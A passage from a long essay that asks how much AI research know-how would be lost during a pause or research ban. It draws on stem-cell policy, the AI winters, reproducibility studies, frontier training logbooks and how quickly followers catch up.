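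American output was 59 percent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but only 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the team could no longer detect a clear gap. Researchers recovered almost completely at the top 25 universities, but only partly elsewhere. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything the government paid for. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001, but the team found no further effect after that.

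Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34 percent of the field's papers from 1999 to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. Both teams found an early lag and a later recovery, but the lag hardly affects the total because, by Vakili's count, only 42 of the period's more than 1,800 papers appeared in the first five years. The teams differ more on what caused the recovery. Vakili and colleagues attribute much of it to state governments, which began funding the work in 2005, whereas Furman and colleagues point out that the recovery had started before most of that money arrived.

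Vakili's data also include countries where laws or social attitudes held the research back more firmly, such as Germany, Japan and France. Together they produced 25 percent of papers on RNA interference but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. A research ban on AI would resemble the German rules more than the American ones, because donors could not make up for a prohibition. If the ban applied worldwide, researchers would also have no unrestricted foreign colleagues to work with.

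However, the stem-cell episode provides little evidence about forgetting. The American field was only three years old in 2001, and its researchers could continue working with animal or adult stem cells, which involve some of the same techniques. They probably lacked money and materials more than skill.

### Leaving research, moving abroad or changing field

How much skill is lost depends largely on where scientists go. Those who leave research stop practising and usually train no successors. Those who move abroad take their skills from their home country but can still use them and teach them to others. Those who change fields keep general skills such as programming and statistics but lose touch with the details of their old work.

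A worldwide AI pause would mostly prevent researchers from continuing their work abroad. But a country that refused to join, and had enough chips, could let them do the research their own countries had banned. It might attract many of them, much as foreign universities gained from the German dismissals. A good deal of know-how would then survive, though probably in a country where the pause's supporters would not want it.

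If every major country took part in a pause, changing fields would probably be the most common outcome for researchers. Other employers pay well for AI skills, so few would face the poverty that drove Soviet scientists into whatever work they could find. Some would move into ordinary software or finance, and others into permitted uses of AI. Their pay could fall, though, because employers now pay them partly for their ability to build the models that a halt would forbid, and because thousands of them might be looking for work at the same time.

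Good outside offers would also make it expensive to retain a core of researchers. Soros's $500 grants made the most difference where scientists had few alternatives, and did not keep people in science in Moscow, where they had more. AI engineers have much better alternatives than Moscow's scientists had in 1993. To keep a few hundred of them, a government would have to pay close to their market salaries, and even that might not be enough for people who could do more interesting work elsewhere.

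Not everyone would return when the pause ended. In Tham's study the grants resumed within months, but five years later the affected group was still less likely to be working in the United States. AI companies could offer returning staff far more than a biology laboratory can, and they would have good reason to do so in a restart. The shortage of new researchers may be harder to fix. Trainees were the most mobile group even when a grant lapsed for a few weeks, and a student who began a doctorate at the start of a five-year research ban would have to choose another subject. When the ban ended, companies could try to rehire experienced researchers, but they would find almost no recent graduates trained in the banned work.

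## What the AI winters did to people and skills

AI research has gone through slumps, known as AI winters, in which funding fell and whole lines of work nearly stopped. They are the only direct record of how AI know-how survives neglect. Four are documented well enough to examine: American machine translation after 1966, British AI after 1973, neural networks after the 1960s, and a slump from the late 1980s that hit expert systems first and neural networks later. Researchers left because they had lost their funding or their hope. No law forbade the work, and anyone who wanted to continue could do so wherever somebody would pay.

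### Machine translation in the United States

In the 1950s the US government began to fund computer programs for translating Russian scientific papers into English. In 1964 the funding agencies set up a committee, usually called ALPAC, which reported in 1966 that there was no prospect of useful machine translation. Hutchins (1996) estimates in *ALPAC* that the agencies had spent perhaps $12 million to $13 million on American research by then. After the report, substantial funding stopped for about twenty years.

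Historians of machine translation have counted projects rather than people. Slocum (1985), in *A Survey of Machine Translation*, found three American projects with government money in early 1973 and none by late 1975. ALPAC probably ended the field, but the decline had started before the committee met, and some of the best people were already leaving. The universities of Washington and Michigan ended their projects in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, while Georgetown University's, for years the largest, received no funding after 1963. Two members of the committee had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress.

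Georgetown's program stayed in use long after its team had gone. The team had made it work on one text, then altered it for the next, until it was hopelessly complex. Georgetown installed it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy. By Slocum's account nobody modified it significantly after that, yet the Italian centre used it until 1976 and Oak Ridge until at least 1979, because a poor translation was better than a slow one or none. Troike (1976) noted in *The Future of MT* that America's working systems produced thousands of usable translations a year from research nearly twenty years old. As with the saved weights of the imaginary laboratory that lost its staff, keeping the software let people go on translating but did not give them the ability to build a better translator.

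A few people did stay in practice. Peter Toma, who had written much of Georgetown's software, left in 1962 and later developed a commercial system called Systran. The US Air Force installed it in 1970, and in 1976 it replaced the old Georgetown program in Italy. At the University of Texas, Winfred Lehmann's group ran out of government money in 1975 and started again in 1978 with funds from Siemens, the German engineering company. Its German–English system went on sale at the end of the 1980s. The group survived the three-year gap, but that is little evidence of how much its members forgot. The loss of new specialists was less visible. Lehmann (1989) pointed out that Georgetown had also been a training centre, which people often overlook when they judge such places.

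Work on machine translation also continued outside the United States. Canada and the European Community had to translate between their official languages, so they had a reason to fund the work whatever Americans thought of it. Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* recounts that a Montreal group that began in 1970 produced a system that translated weather forecasts every day from 1976.

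Statistical methods did nearly disappear from machine translation. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation had extracted translation rules from statistics on a large collection of Russian physics texts. Statistical methods became prominent again only from 1989, when an IBM group applied techniques from speech recognition to the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. The quality of the results surprised most translation researchers. The IBM group had learned its methods in speech recognition, where people had kept using statistics, so it did not need to recover them from RAND's veterans.

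The time the United States lost is hard to estimate. Troike wanted the funding back but called the cut timely, because he thought the existing programs had gone as far as the computers and linguistics of the 1960s allowed. If he was right, much of the delay would have happened even with the teams still in place.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

In 1972 the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for his opinion of AI. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but saw little value in the work that connected them, such as general-purpose robots. The council published his report in 1973, and funding for much of British AI collapsed.

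The University of Edinburgh had the most to lose. Donald Michie's department had produced nearly 80 papers, books and theses in five years, and its robot, FREDDY, was known around the world. The project lost its funding in February 1973. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) describes a "mass exodus" in which most of the scientists who lost their posts found new ones overseas, and says that the most gifted tend to leave first because they can find jobs most easily. Michie gives no headcount and was writing from memory about the closure of his own project, but his account fits the better evidence from Soviet science, where many leading researchers also went abroad.

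Researchers who stayed often worked under labels other than AI. A theoretical psychology group at Edinburgh developed into a department of cognitive science, and a department of computational logic did much to start logic programming, a way of writing software as logical statements. Edinburgh still had an AI department in 1984. But British academics lost confidence in the subject for almost a decade, according to Complex Events' *Lighthill Report*, and nobody attempted another major effort until September 1982.

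That effort became part of the Alvey programme, which the government launched in 1983 after Japan announced plans for a new generation of intelligent computers. Alvey had a budget of £350 million, or about £940 million at 2018 prices. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes it as still the largest British programme of its kind. AI was one of Alvey's four subjects, but Michie recalls that officials carefully avoided the term and called the work "intelligent knowledge-based systems". He says machine learning did not fit easily under this label, so private companies and individuals had to rescue some of it.

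The Alvey programme had funding before it had enough researchers. *Information Technology skills shortage* reports that the planning committee became alarmed because it could not see where the extra researchers would come from. The government first responded by funding 70 new university posts in information technology and 1,000 extra postgraduate places, mainly for graduates of other subjects (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1983).

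Lord Flowers, who had commissioned Lighthill's report, was among those who explained the shortage to the House of Lords in January 1984. He said that Britain needed to educate and employ at least twice as many graduates over the next five years if Alvey was to produce results within a decade (Hansard, 1984). Most of the first new lecturing posts were already filled. He thought the shortage arose because British industry had offered too few jobs, so that many of the best graduates went abroad, especially to the United States, and universities shrank.

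Flowers was talking about software and electronic engineers in general. Lighthill's report can't have caused a shortage that large, and none of these figures separates AI from the rest of computing. They are better evidence that a government restarting a technical field with too few trained people expects to spend about five years educating more and to wait about ten for results. Some of the missing experts were easier to recover. Stansell reported in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that the programme won praise for luring top scientists back to Britain, with skills they had kept using in foreign laboratories.

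### Neural networks after the 1960s

A neural network is a program, or sometimes a machine, made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built an early one, the perceptron. In 1969 *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn certain simple distinctions. Minsky later said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that the book put a stop to them.

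Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that two of the three main American neural network groups had given up by about 1966. They knew that networks with several layers could do far more, but they could not find a reliable way to train them. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", recalled Bernard Widrow, who led the group at Stanford. These are memories from more than twenty years later, but the researchers' publications from the early 1960s also describe the problem.

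Widrow's group moved into signal processing and brought its best idea, a rule for adjusting the connections in a neural network that he had invented with his student Marcian Hoff. Engineers used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to make modems faster. By 1990 it was in even the cheapest modems, so more people were using the rule during the winter than before it.

The group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to the rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Its members did not know LISP, the programming language their rivals used, so they hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them. They then needed a year and a half to two years to persuade the Defense Department to fund a mobile robot. The robot, Shakey, made the group a leading centre in its new field. So an able team that stayed together could change fields within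 a few years, but its members then had little reason to go back.

Rosenblatt carried on at Cornell with less and less money. He was building a large machine called Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak, when he died in a boating accident in 1971. Olazaran found information about the project "deeply buried" and had to piece it together from colleagues' recollections. Of the three groups' work, this comes closest to a loss of knowledge, because the project had one leader, he left it unfinished, and no one continued it.

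In the 1970s neural network research survived in small groups that mostly studied the brain or human memory. Olazaran names twelve researchers who kept working on it, five in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan, and says his list is incomplete. One of those in Europe was Geoffrey Hinton, then a young British researcher.

The field recovered in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, which calculates, layer by layer, how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. The groups of the 1960s had never had such a method, so forgetting cannot explain most of the twenty-year delay, though the winter may still have lengthened it. Paul Werbos had described how to use backpropagation for neural networks in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, but so few people were working on the subject that hardly anyone took up a discovery the field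 might have recognised immediately before it shrank.

Once the method was known to work, the field grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT, whose figures Olazaran reports, reached these numbers by counting authors of papers. One of the first meetings, in 1985, had 60 participants, and a conference in 1988 had 2,200. The International Neural Network Society, founded in 1987, had 3,500 members by 1989.

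Very few of the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s were veterans. When Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990, three quarters had entered the field since 1984. About a third came from electrical engineering and nearly a fifth from the physical sciences, and they already knew most of the mathematics they needed. Bernard Widrow, one of the veterans, attended a conference in Utah in 1986 where a speaker mentioned work he had done in 1963. Nobody there recognized him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. Two years later he was president of the neural network society. By then the newcomers had rebuilt the field largely without him, and the learning rule he and Hoff invented had returned to it from signal processing.

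These counts include everyone who published, and people could publish without being highly skilled. Some newcomers joined because the field was fashionable, and many left when it no longer was.

### Expert systems, and neural networks again

In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs that apply a large set of rules to a specialised task, such as diagnosing a fault. Engineers usually obtained the rules by interviewing a human expert and writing down what the expert said.

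Michie blames this method for much of the disappointment that followed. He argues that as people become skilled, they lose the ability to describe what they do, so interviews capture only part of their knowledge. He preferred rule induction, which means collecting examples of experts' decisions and letting a program work out the rules. The German company Brainware used this approach to build a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens. Michie had long promoted rule induction, so he was not neutral. If he is right, the expert-system industry struggled partly because interviews missed experts' tacit knowledge.

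Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date, and from 1987 cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for the specialised machines that ran many of them. Attendance at the main American AI conference passed 5,000 in the mid-1980s, then fell by more than half over the following years. Many of the people who stopped coming were probably vendors and customers. Programmers who had built expert systems moved into ordinary business software, where rule-based programs for tasks such as approving loans remained common under other names.

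Neural networks went out of favour more gradually. During the 1990s researchers developed other learning methods, notably support vector machines, which did as well or better on the small data sets of the time and were easier to analyse mathematically. The annual conference now called NeurIPS, which about 750 people had attended in Denver in 1987, continued throughout, but most of its papers were eventually about other methods. Several neural network researchers remember reviewers rejecting papers because they were about neural networks, but there is little other evidence for this, and authors are poor judges of why their papers were rejected.

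This second winter was much milder than the first. People who changed methods usually stayed in machine learning. They lost practice in training neural networks but kept using related skills in data, statistics and optimisation.

### How a small group kept the craft alive

Industry preserved some of the skill because neural networks were useful there. At Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, Yann LeCun and his colleagues built networks that read handwritten numbers on cheques. By LeCun's account, such systems were reading more than a tenth of all American cheques around 2000. But the company had split up in 1996, and the research team had moved to other projects. As with the Georgetown translator, the product kept working after its makers stopped improving it.

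In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a small programme on neural computation under Hinton, who had spent most of his career at the University of Toronto. Its members included LeCun, by then at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The programme paid for regular meetings and summer schools, while the members' universities covered most of the cost of research. It in effect retained a core of researchers, though nobody had planned this. It gave people in different cities a reason to keep comparing results and let students learn from several experienced researchers instead of one. Popular accounts that credit these three men alone with saving the field are unfair to others such as Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland worked on neural networks throughout this period and won several image-recognition contests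 in 2011.

Researchers also wrote down some of the craft. *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade*, a handbook that Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller edited in 1998, grew out of a 1996 workshop. The editors explain that practitioners picked up such tricks through experience and word of mouth, and that most of the tricks were in people's heads or in the back pages of conference papers. In the best-known chapter, LeCun and three co-authors advise readers to shuffle the training examples, rescale the inputs so that they average zero, and choose starting weights that keep each unit in the range where it can learn. They also give the reason for each piece of advice, which a reader needs in order to know when to ignore it.

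A much larger edition of the handbook followed in 2012, with new chapters by Bengio, Hinton and others on deep networks (those with many layers). No experiment has compared newcomers with and without the handbook, so its effect is unknown. The second edition recorded the knowledge of people who were still training networks, which is why it could include fourteen years of new advice.

### The rebound after 2012

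In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with him on an entry for ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from their network's first five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. Within two years nearly all serious entries were neural networks.

The network used LeCun's basic design from 1989 and was trained with backpropagation. It also used several recent techniques, including a simpler kind of unit that learned faster. The team had 1.2 million labelled photographs and trained the network in less than a week on two graphics chips made for video games. In later talks Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in earlier decades: the data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers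 chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of unit. The last two are matters of know-how, and Hinton's own circle had worked out much of how to fix them only a few years earlier.

Chips and data probably limited progress for most of the winter, and a shortage of skilled people may have mattered at the end. Nvidia made its graphics chips much easier to program for scientific work in 2007, and the ImageNet contest began in 2010. If the chips and data were ready by then, the shortage delayed the breakthrough by about five years at most, and more likely by two or three. If hundreds of laboratories had been training neural networks in 2007, one of them might well have tried a large network on the new chips sooner.

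At first the skill spread through people, much as it had among the laser builders Collins studied. Around 2010, Hinton's students interned at Microsoft, IBM and Google and showed speech-recognition teams how to use deep networks. For a short time, people with this experience were so scarce that hiring them was extremely expensive. In 2013 Google bought a company consisting of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever for $44 million, according to the journalist Cade Metz. Facebook hired LeCun the same year.

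The shortage eased quickly for ordinary work. Stanford's course on neural networks for image recognition grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017, and attendance at NeurIPS rose from under 2,000 in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2019. Free software helped as much as teaching did. Earlier researchers had often worked out the equations for adjusting each layer by hand and written their own code to run on graphics chips. By 2015 a student could describe a network in a few lines and let a program such as Google's TensorFlow do both jobs. Newcomers therefore had less to learn than veterans and could test what they learned within hours.

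### Why a pause would differ from a winter

In some ways the AI winters make a pause look more dangerous than it would be. People stayed away from neural networks for years because they believed the approach had failed, whereas after a pause everyone would know that the old methods worked, and companies would compete to hire anyone who could use them. There would also be more people to preserve the skills. A dozen or so scattered researchers kept neural networks going in the 1970s, while even by a cautious estimate, thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI today. Today's researchers also leave far better records than Rosenblatt did.

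In other ways, the comparison understates the likely loss of skills. During the winters, people preserved their skills by renaming their work, moving abroad or finding a company with a use for it. A training halt would leave these routes open for small-scale research, but a research ban that most countries enforced would close them, and a group like CIFAR's could not meet legally under it. Renaming the work would not help, because inspectors would look at what a team was doing.

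One person could also know the whole craft then. Krizhevsky trained his network on a computer in his bedroom. A few enthusiasts who met twice a year could not maintain the skills needed to train a frontier model today.

The historical record is also biased toward ideas that came back, such as backpropagation and statistical translation. If an idea died with its last supporter and nobody has had it since, no one knows to count it as a loss.

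Faster computers may also have hidden some of the damage. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. A newcomer in 1986 or 2012 could thus get better results than a more skilled veteran of the previous boom by training a bigger network on more data. If a long halt also stopped the development of better chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would, returning developers would not have faster computers to make up for what they had forgotten.

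## How much of today's AI know-how is unwritten

During the AI winters, a few scattered groups could preserve an entire area of expertise. Whether that would work today depends partly on how much of the know-how is already in papers, code and manuals. Nobody has measured this directly. The closest measurements come from attempts to reproduce published machine learning results. If a competent reader can't get a method to work from the paper, its authors probably knew something they did not write down.

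These tests show what is missing from public documents. A company restarting work after a pause would also have its private code, logs and notes.

### Rebuilding methods from papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes one of the largest manual tests of reproducibility. Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at their authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. He reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5 percent.

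He also sent authors questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. As in the laser study, the written instructions stay the same and only the personal contact differs, so help from authors is a rough measure of tacit knowledge.

The emails alone probably don't explain all of the difference between 85 percent and 4 percent. Authors who answer questions may also write more clearly or have sounder results, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him more motivated to continue. Most of his successes needed no help. He had no contact with the authors of the other 205 papers and reproduced 139 of them, more than half of the whole sample. Answers from authors can explain at most 22 successes, or about 9 percent of the sample, though he might have reproduced more papers if he had asked more authors.

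Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but from memory he lists ambiguous notation, missing steps, missing settings, and equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself. Authors could have supplied any of these in a few lines, but nobody had bothered to write them down, as with the need for gloves in the Iranian centrifuge plant.

Rediscovering unwritten know-how could still take a long time. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) worked out how long 90 of his successful paper reproductions took. Half took less than about 54 days, but the average was 219 days because a few took years. He worked on them on and off, so these figures overstate the effort.

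Raff's most worrying result for frontier AI is that he never reproduced a paper that required a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. He could not tell whether the software was too immature or the papers left out too much about how the machines were organised. All his results also depend on one person's skills and interests. Many of the papers described well-known methods, so he could also consult lecture notes.

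### A 1989 network, rebuilt in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, tried something similar with a much older paper. He rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had described in 1989. The network read handwritten digits from postcodes, had fewer than 10,000 weights, and learned from 7,291 small images. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and Karpathy's took 90 seconds on a laptop. His network misread 82 of about 2,000 test images, compared with 102 in the paper.

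The text had preserved the method well, but several smaller things were missing. Karpathy thought it read much like a modern paper, with a data set, a network design, a training procedure and error rates. The original images had apparently disappeared, so he substituted similar ones from a later collection. The formula for the starting weights seemed to have lost a decimal point and a square root sign, perhaps when somebody made the digital copy. LeCun's team had also chosen not to explain how they connected two of the layers.

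Karpathy filled these gaps by guessing, and he could guess well because he had trained neural networks for years. For example, he suspected a missing square root because he knew what starting weights need to do. Someone who read the paper after a thirty-year halt would have the same text but much less of that background. A bad guess also set Karpathy back only 90 seconds, while a failed frontier run can waste weeks.

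### Newer papers, with code

AI researchers now publish code and data with their papers much more often. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), an analysis of 56,800 publications, found that the share with both rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. It also estimates that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent over the same period, but that estimate is based on the papers' documentation, not on rerunning the experiments.

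The trend may have reversed since then. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they studied. In their experience, authors withhold code because their company wants secrecy, because they had no time to tidy it, or because the developer left. A halt would make the last reason much more common.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked what authors had released with 687 papers from a 2025 conference. A third came with code, data and model weights, 44 percent lacked the weights, and 13 percent lacked the code. When the team needed to know how much computing 100 of the experiments would take, it found this figure directly in only 20 papers. The best AI agents reproduced 41 percent of the papers that came with all three and 15 percent of those without code.

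Having a paper's code is often not enough to reproduce its results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a check of 133 tables and figures in 36 papers, in which an AI agent ran each paper's code. The first attempt failed for 85 of them, though most of these failures required no correction, since private data or a very long experiment can also prevent a rerun. Human reviewers sent the papers' authors 20 queries about problems such as missing code and mismatches with the paper. With the authors' answers and repairs, the reviewers closed all 20, although some results remained unverified.

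The authors had a strong reason to cooperate, because the conference would not publish a paper with an open query. They had also finished the work recently. Ten years into a halt, many authors would have changed jobs and forgotten the details.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes one such gap in detail. The researchers wanted to repeat another team's work on language models, but that team's paper summarised the central search procedure in seven lines. They had to reconstruct the procedure, the way the team had sorted its test questions by difficulty, and the code behind some of the results. The original team released the search code after they requested it in a public comment, so they could check their reconstruction of the procedure against it.

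People who solve such problems often don't record how. *ReproBridge* (2026) points out that the fixes remain in conversations or command histories, so the next person has to find them again.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, use a scheme of Harry Collins's to sort what authors leave out:

- Relational knowledge consists of details that authors omit because they expect readers to know earlier work. A newcomer can usually recover it from the code of the papers they cite.
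- Somatic knowledge comes from experience, such as being able to tell from a training log whether a program is working properly. A newcomer has to run experiments to acquire it.
- Collective knowledge consists of habits that a whole research community shares, such as standard ways of preparing data. A newcomer has to compare many projects to see it.

Archived code would preserve much of the relational and collective knowledge through a long halt. Somatic knowledge would return only with practice.

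### What frontier training adds to the recipe

Most of these experiments are tiny compared with training a frontier model. Companies that publish reports on large models usually describe the network's design and the main training settings. To repeat the work, a new team would also have to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips running, diagnose failures and decide which experiments are worth running.

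AI companies probably publish least about their training data. A language model learns from a blend of web pages, code, books and other text. Engineers decide how strictly to filter each source, how much of it to use, and which material to save for the last stage of training. They usually try several blends on small models and pick one for the large run. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described the design of its V3 model in detail but wrote far less about how it chose the 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model learned from. This omission may matter a great deal, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, more than new algorithms, may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency.

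Engineers have documented equipment failures better. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model about as large as GPT-3, which its engineers trained on 992 chips over two months. Hardware faults forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, they resumed from an earlier copy of the model and made smaller updates to it. At one point they switched to a simpler training method, saw progress stall, and switched back. The logbook is unusually valuable because it includes the failures. It records what the engineers tried and roughly in what order, but it has less about why they expected a remedy to work.

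Two years later Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, but software handled all but three of the stops without significant manual work by engineers. Meta had thus turned much of the know-how in the OPT logbook into tools.

In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a training playbook of more than 200 pages. It explains how the company built SmolLM3, a small language model, and why it made each main choice. After training the model on a trillion tokens, the team noticed that it was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. A programming error had given several chips the same random numbers for their starting weights, and the team had to start again. Nothing had crashed and the loss curve looked normal, but the team found the error because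 it had kept results from the earlier model and could work out what had changed.

Hugging Face's playbook shows that engineers can write down a surprising amount of their craft when they have time and permission. It also shows how much practice went into a single successful run, since experiments and debugging used more than half as much computing as the final training. Some groups publish nearly everything, including their data, as with Apertus, a Swiss model that Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) praises for its openness. But its makers did not design it to compete with frontier models, and frontier companies have a commercial reason not to publish a similar playbook.

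Choosing experiments may be the hardest skill to record. Researchers test most ideas on small models because large runs cost too much, then judge which results will hold at full scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares multi-query attention, which did not reduce the computing needed for training, with the transformer, which reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Some ideas help little or do harm in small models and become valuable only in large ones, so a team that trusted its small experiments completely would discard some of the best ideas. Researchers learn when to distrust small experiments by seeing many ideas succeed or fail at full scale, which few people have had the chance to do.

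### Pay, secrecy and hiring

Companies pay a few AI researchers as if they know things that others cannot easily learn. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute of a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, top 1 percent earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, adjusted for inflation. The equivalent figure in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

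High pay for researchers is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than it seems, because even a small improvement is worth a lot to a company that spends heavily on computing. A researcher who makes a $10 billion computing budget 3 percent more productive is worth $300 million to the company. It might pay that much for talent as well as for knowledge, and talent would survive a halt even if the knowledge did not. In their brain drain essay, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that technology companies are betting on a legend of lone geniuses, when teams and institutions do most of the important work. If they are right, a halt would do more harm through the breakup of teams than through the loss of star researchers.

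Secrecy has increased. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method. In the Chicago study, researchers who moved permanently from universities to companies published 65 percent fewer papers a year and filed many more patents. But secret knowledge is not necessarily tacit, since a company may have a complete internal manual for preparing data that it never publishes.

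Hiring spreads both secret and tacit knowledge. Employees who change jobs aren't allowed to take documents, but they keep their memories and skills. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and less than two years later it released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time. The founders' experience must have helped. However, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, notes that many people believe Grok 3 used a very large amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A company restarting after a pause could make up for some of its lost skill in the same way if it had plenty of chips.

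### How quickly followers caught up

Other companies have caught up quickly, which is the strongest evidence that little essential know-how is confined to a few people. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how to train such a model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published much of its method.

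DeepSeek did this without hiring OpenAI's veterans. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that most of its core technical posts went to recent graduates or people with a year or two of experience. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, found that more than half of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers had never left China to study or work, and that about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Most of them therefore cannot have learned by working alongside American experts, the way Collins's laser builders learned from people with a working laser.

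DeepSeek's staff were young, but as a team they were experienced. The company had been releasing language models since 2023, and the investment fund that created it had been running clusters of thousands of AI chips before that. The young staff therefore had a place to practise and colleagues who already knew the equipment, both of which new graduates would lack after a research ban.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has tried to measure catching up more generally. For each level of ability on a combined set of tests, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the model that reached it with the least training computation so far, and tracks how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median estimate is that it fell by a factor of 16 each year, while a weighted average gives 60. Taking other evidence into account, the post estimates a factor of about 20,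 with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The main figures are all much higher than the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use in the draft treaty.

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen model that had taken about 8 × 10^24 operations to train. About seven and a half months later, it released another that performed better with about 8 × 10^23, a tenth as many. Alibaba was improving on its own work, so this example isn't evidence about outsiders, but many of the other models in the data come from different companies.

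Shah doubted the method because its results varied widely between ability levels. In one version, the yearly factor ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000. He also pointed out that companies may tune later models to the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. Even so, he agreed that a yearly factor of three was too low for catching up, and his own forecast for one ability level implied a factor of about 13.

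Followers could catch up quickly for reasons other than the know-how being simple. They read published papers and study open models. They also know that a result is possible, which was one of the main advantages the physicists had in the Nth Country Experiment. And they can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation, which transfers some ability without revealing how the original developer achieved it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, but said the web pages they trained on could have included text written by AI.

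A company restarting after a pause would have some of the same advantages as followers, since it could keep the papers and the old model and would know that the method works. But it would lack a field full of people actively doing the work. The speed of followers shows that know-how spreads easily between active teams. It is much weaker evidence that a dispersed team could resume its work where it stopped.

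### Know-how that would have gone out of date anyway

A halt would do less harm than the amount forgotten suggests, because AI know-how goes out of date. If half of a laboratory's detailed know-how went out of date every year, only about 3 percent would still be useful after five years, and forgetting the rest would hardly matter. The real rate is unknown, but how quickly followers reduce their computing needs suggests that companies replace many methods within a year or two.

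Better methods have made it less important for at least one team to know how to handle sudden jumps in the loss during a large training run. OPT's engineers had to deal with these jumps repeatedly in 2022. In 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 without any jump it could not recover from and without ever going back to an earlier saved copy of the model. An engineer who stopped work in 2022 and forgot how to handle OPT's instabilities would have lost little that DeepSeek needed two years later.

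After matching the 1989 results in his experiment, Karpathy added techniques developed since then, such as a better measure of error and slight random shifts of the images. He cut the mistakes from 82 to 32 without more original images or a larger network. The techniques were all in the open literature, and the basic method had not changed in 33 years. The field's most durable knowledge also seems to be what people have written down and taught most widely.

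A research ban would stop methods from changing, so obsolescence would do much less to limit the harm from lost know-how. When the ban ended, the old recipe would still be the best available, and a team that had forgotten its details would have to rediscover them or find an alternative that worked. Active researchers also gain new know-how as they discard the old, which a halted team does not. For a long ban, it would therefore make sense to keep people who know how to find good settings, as well as files that list a particular year's settings.

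### The know-how most at risk

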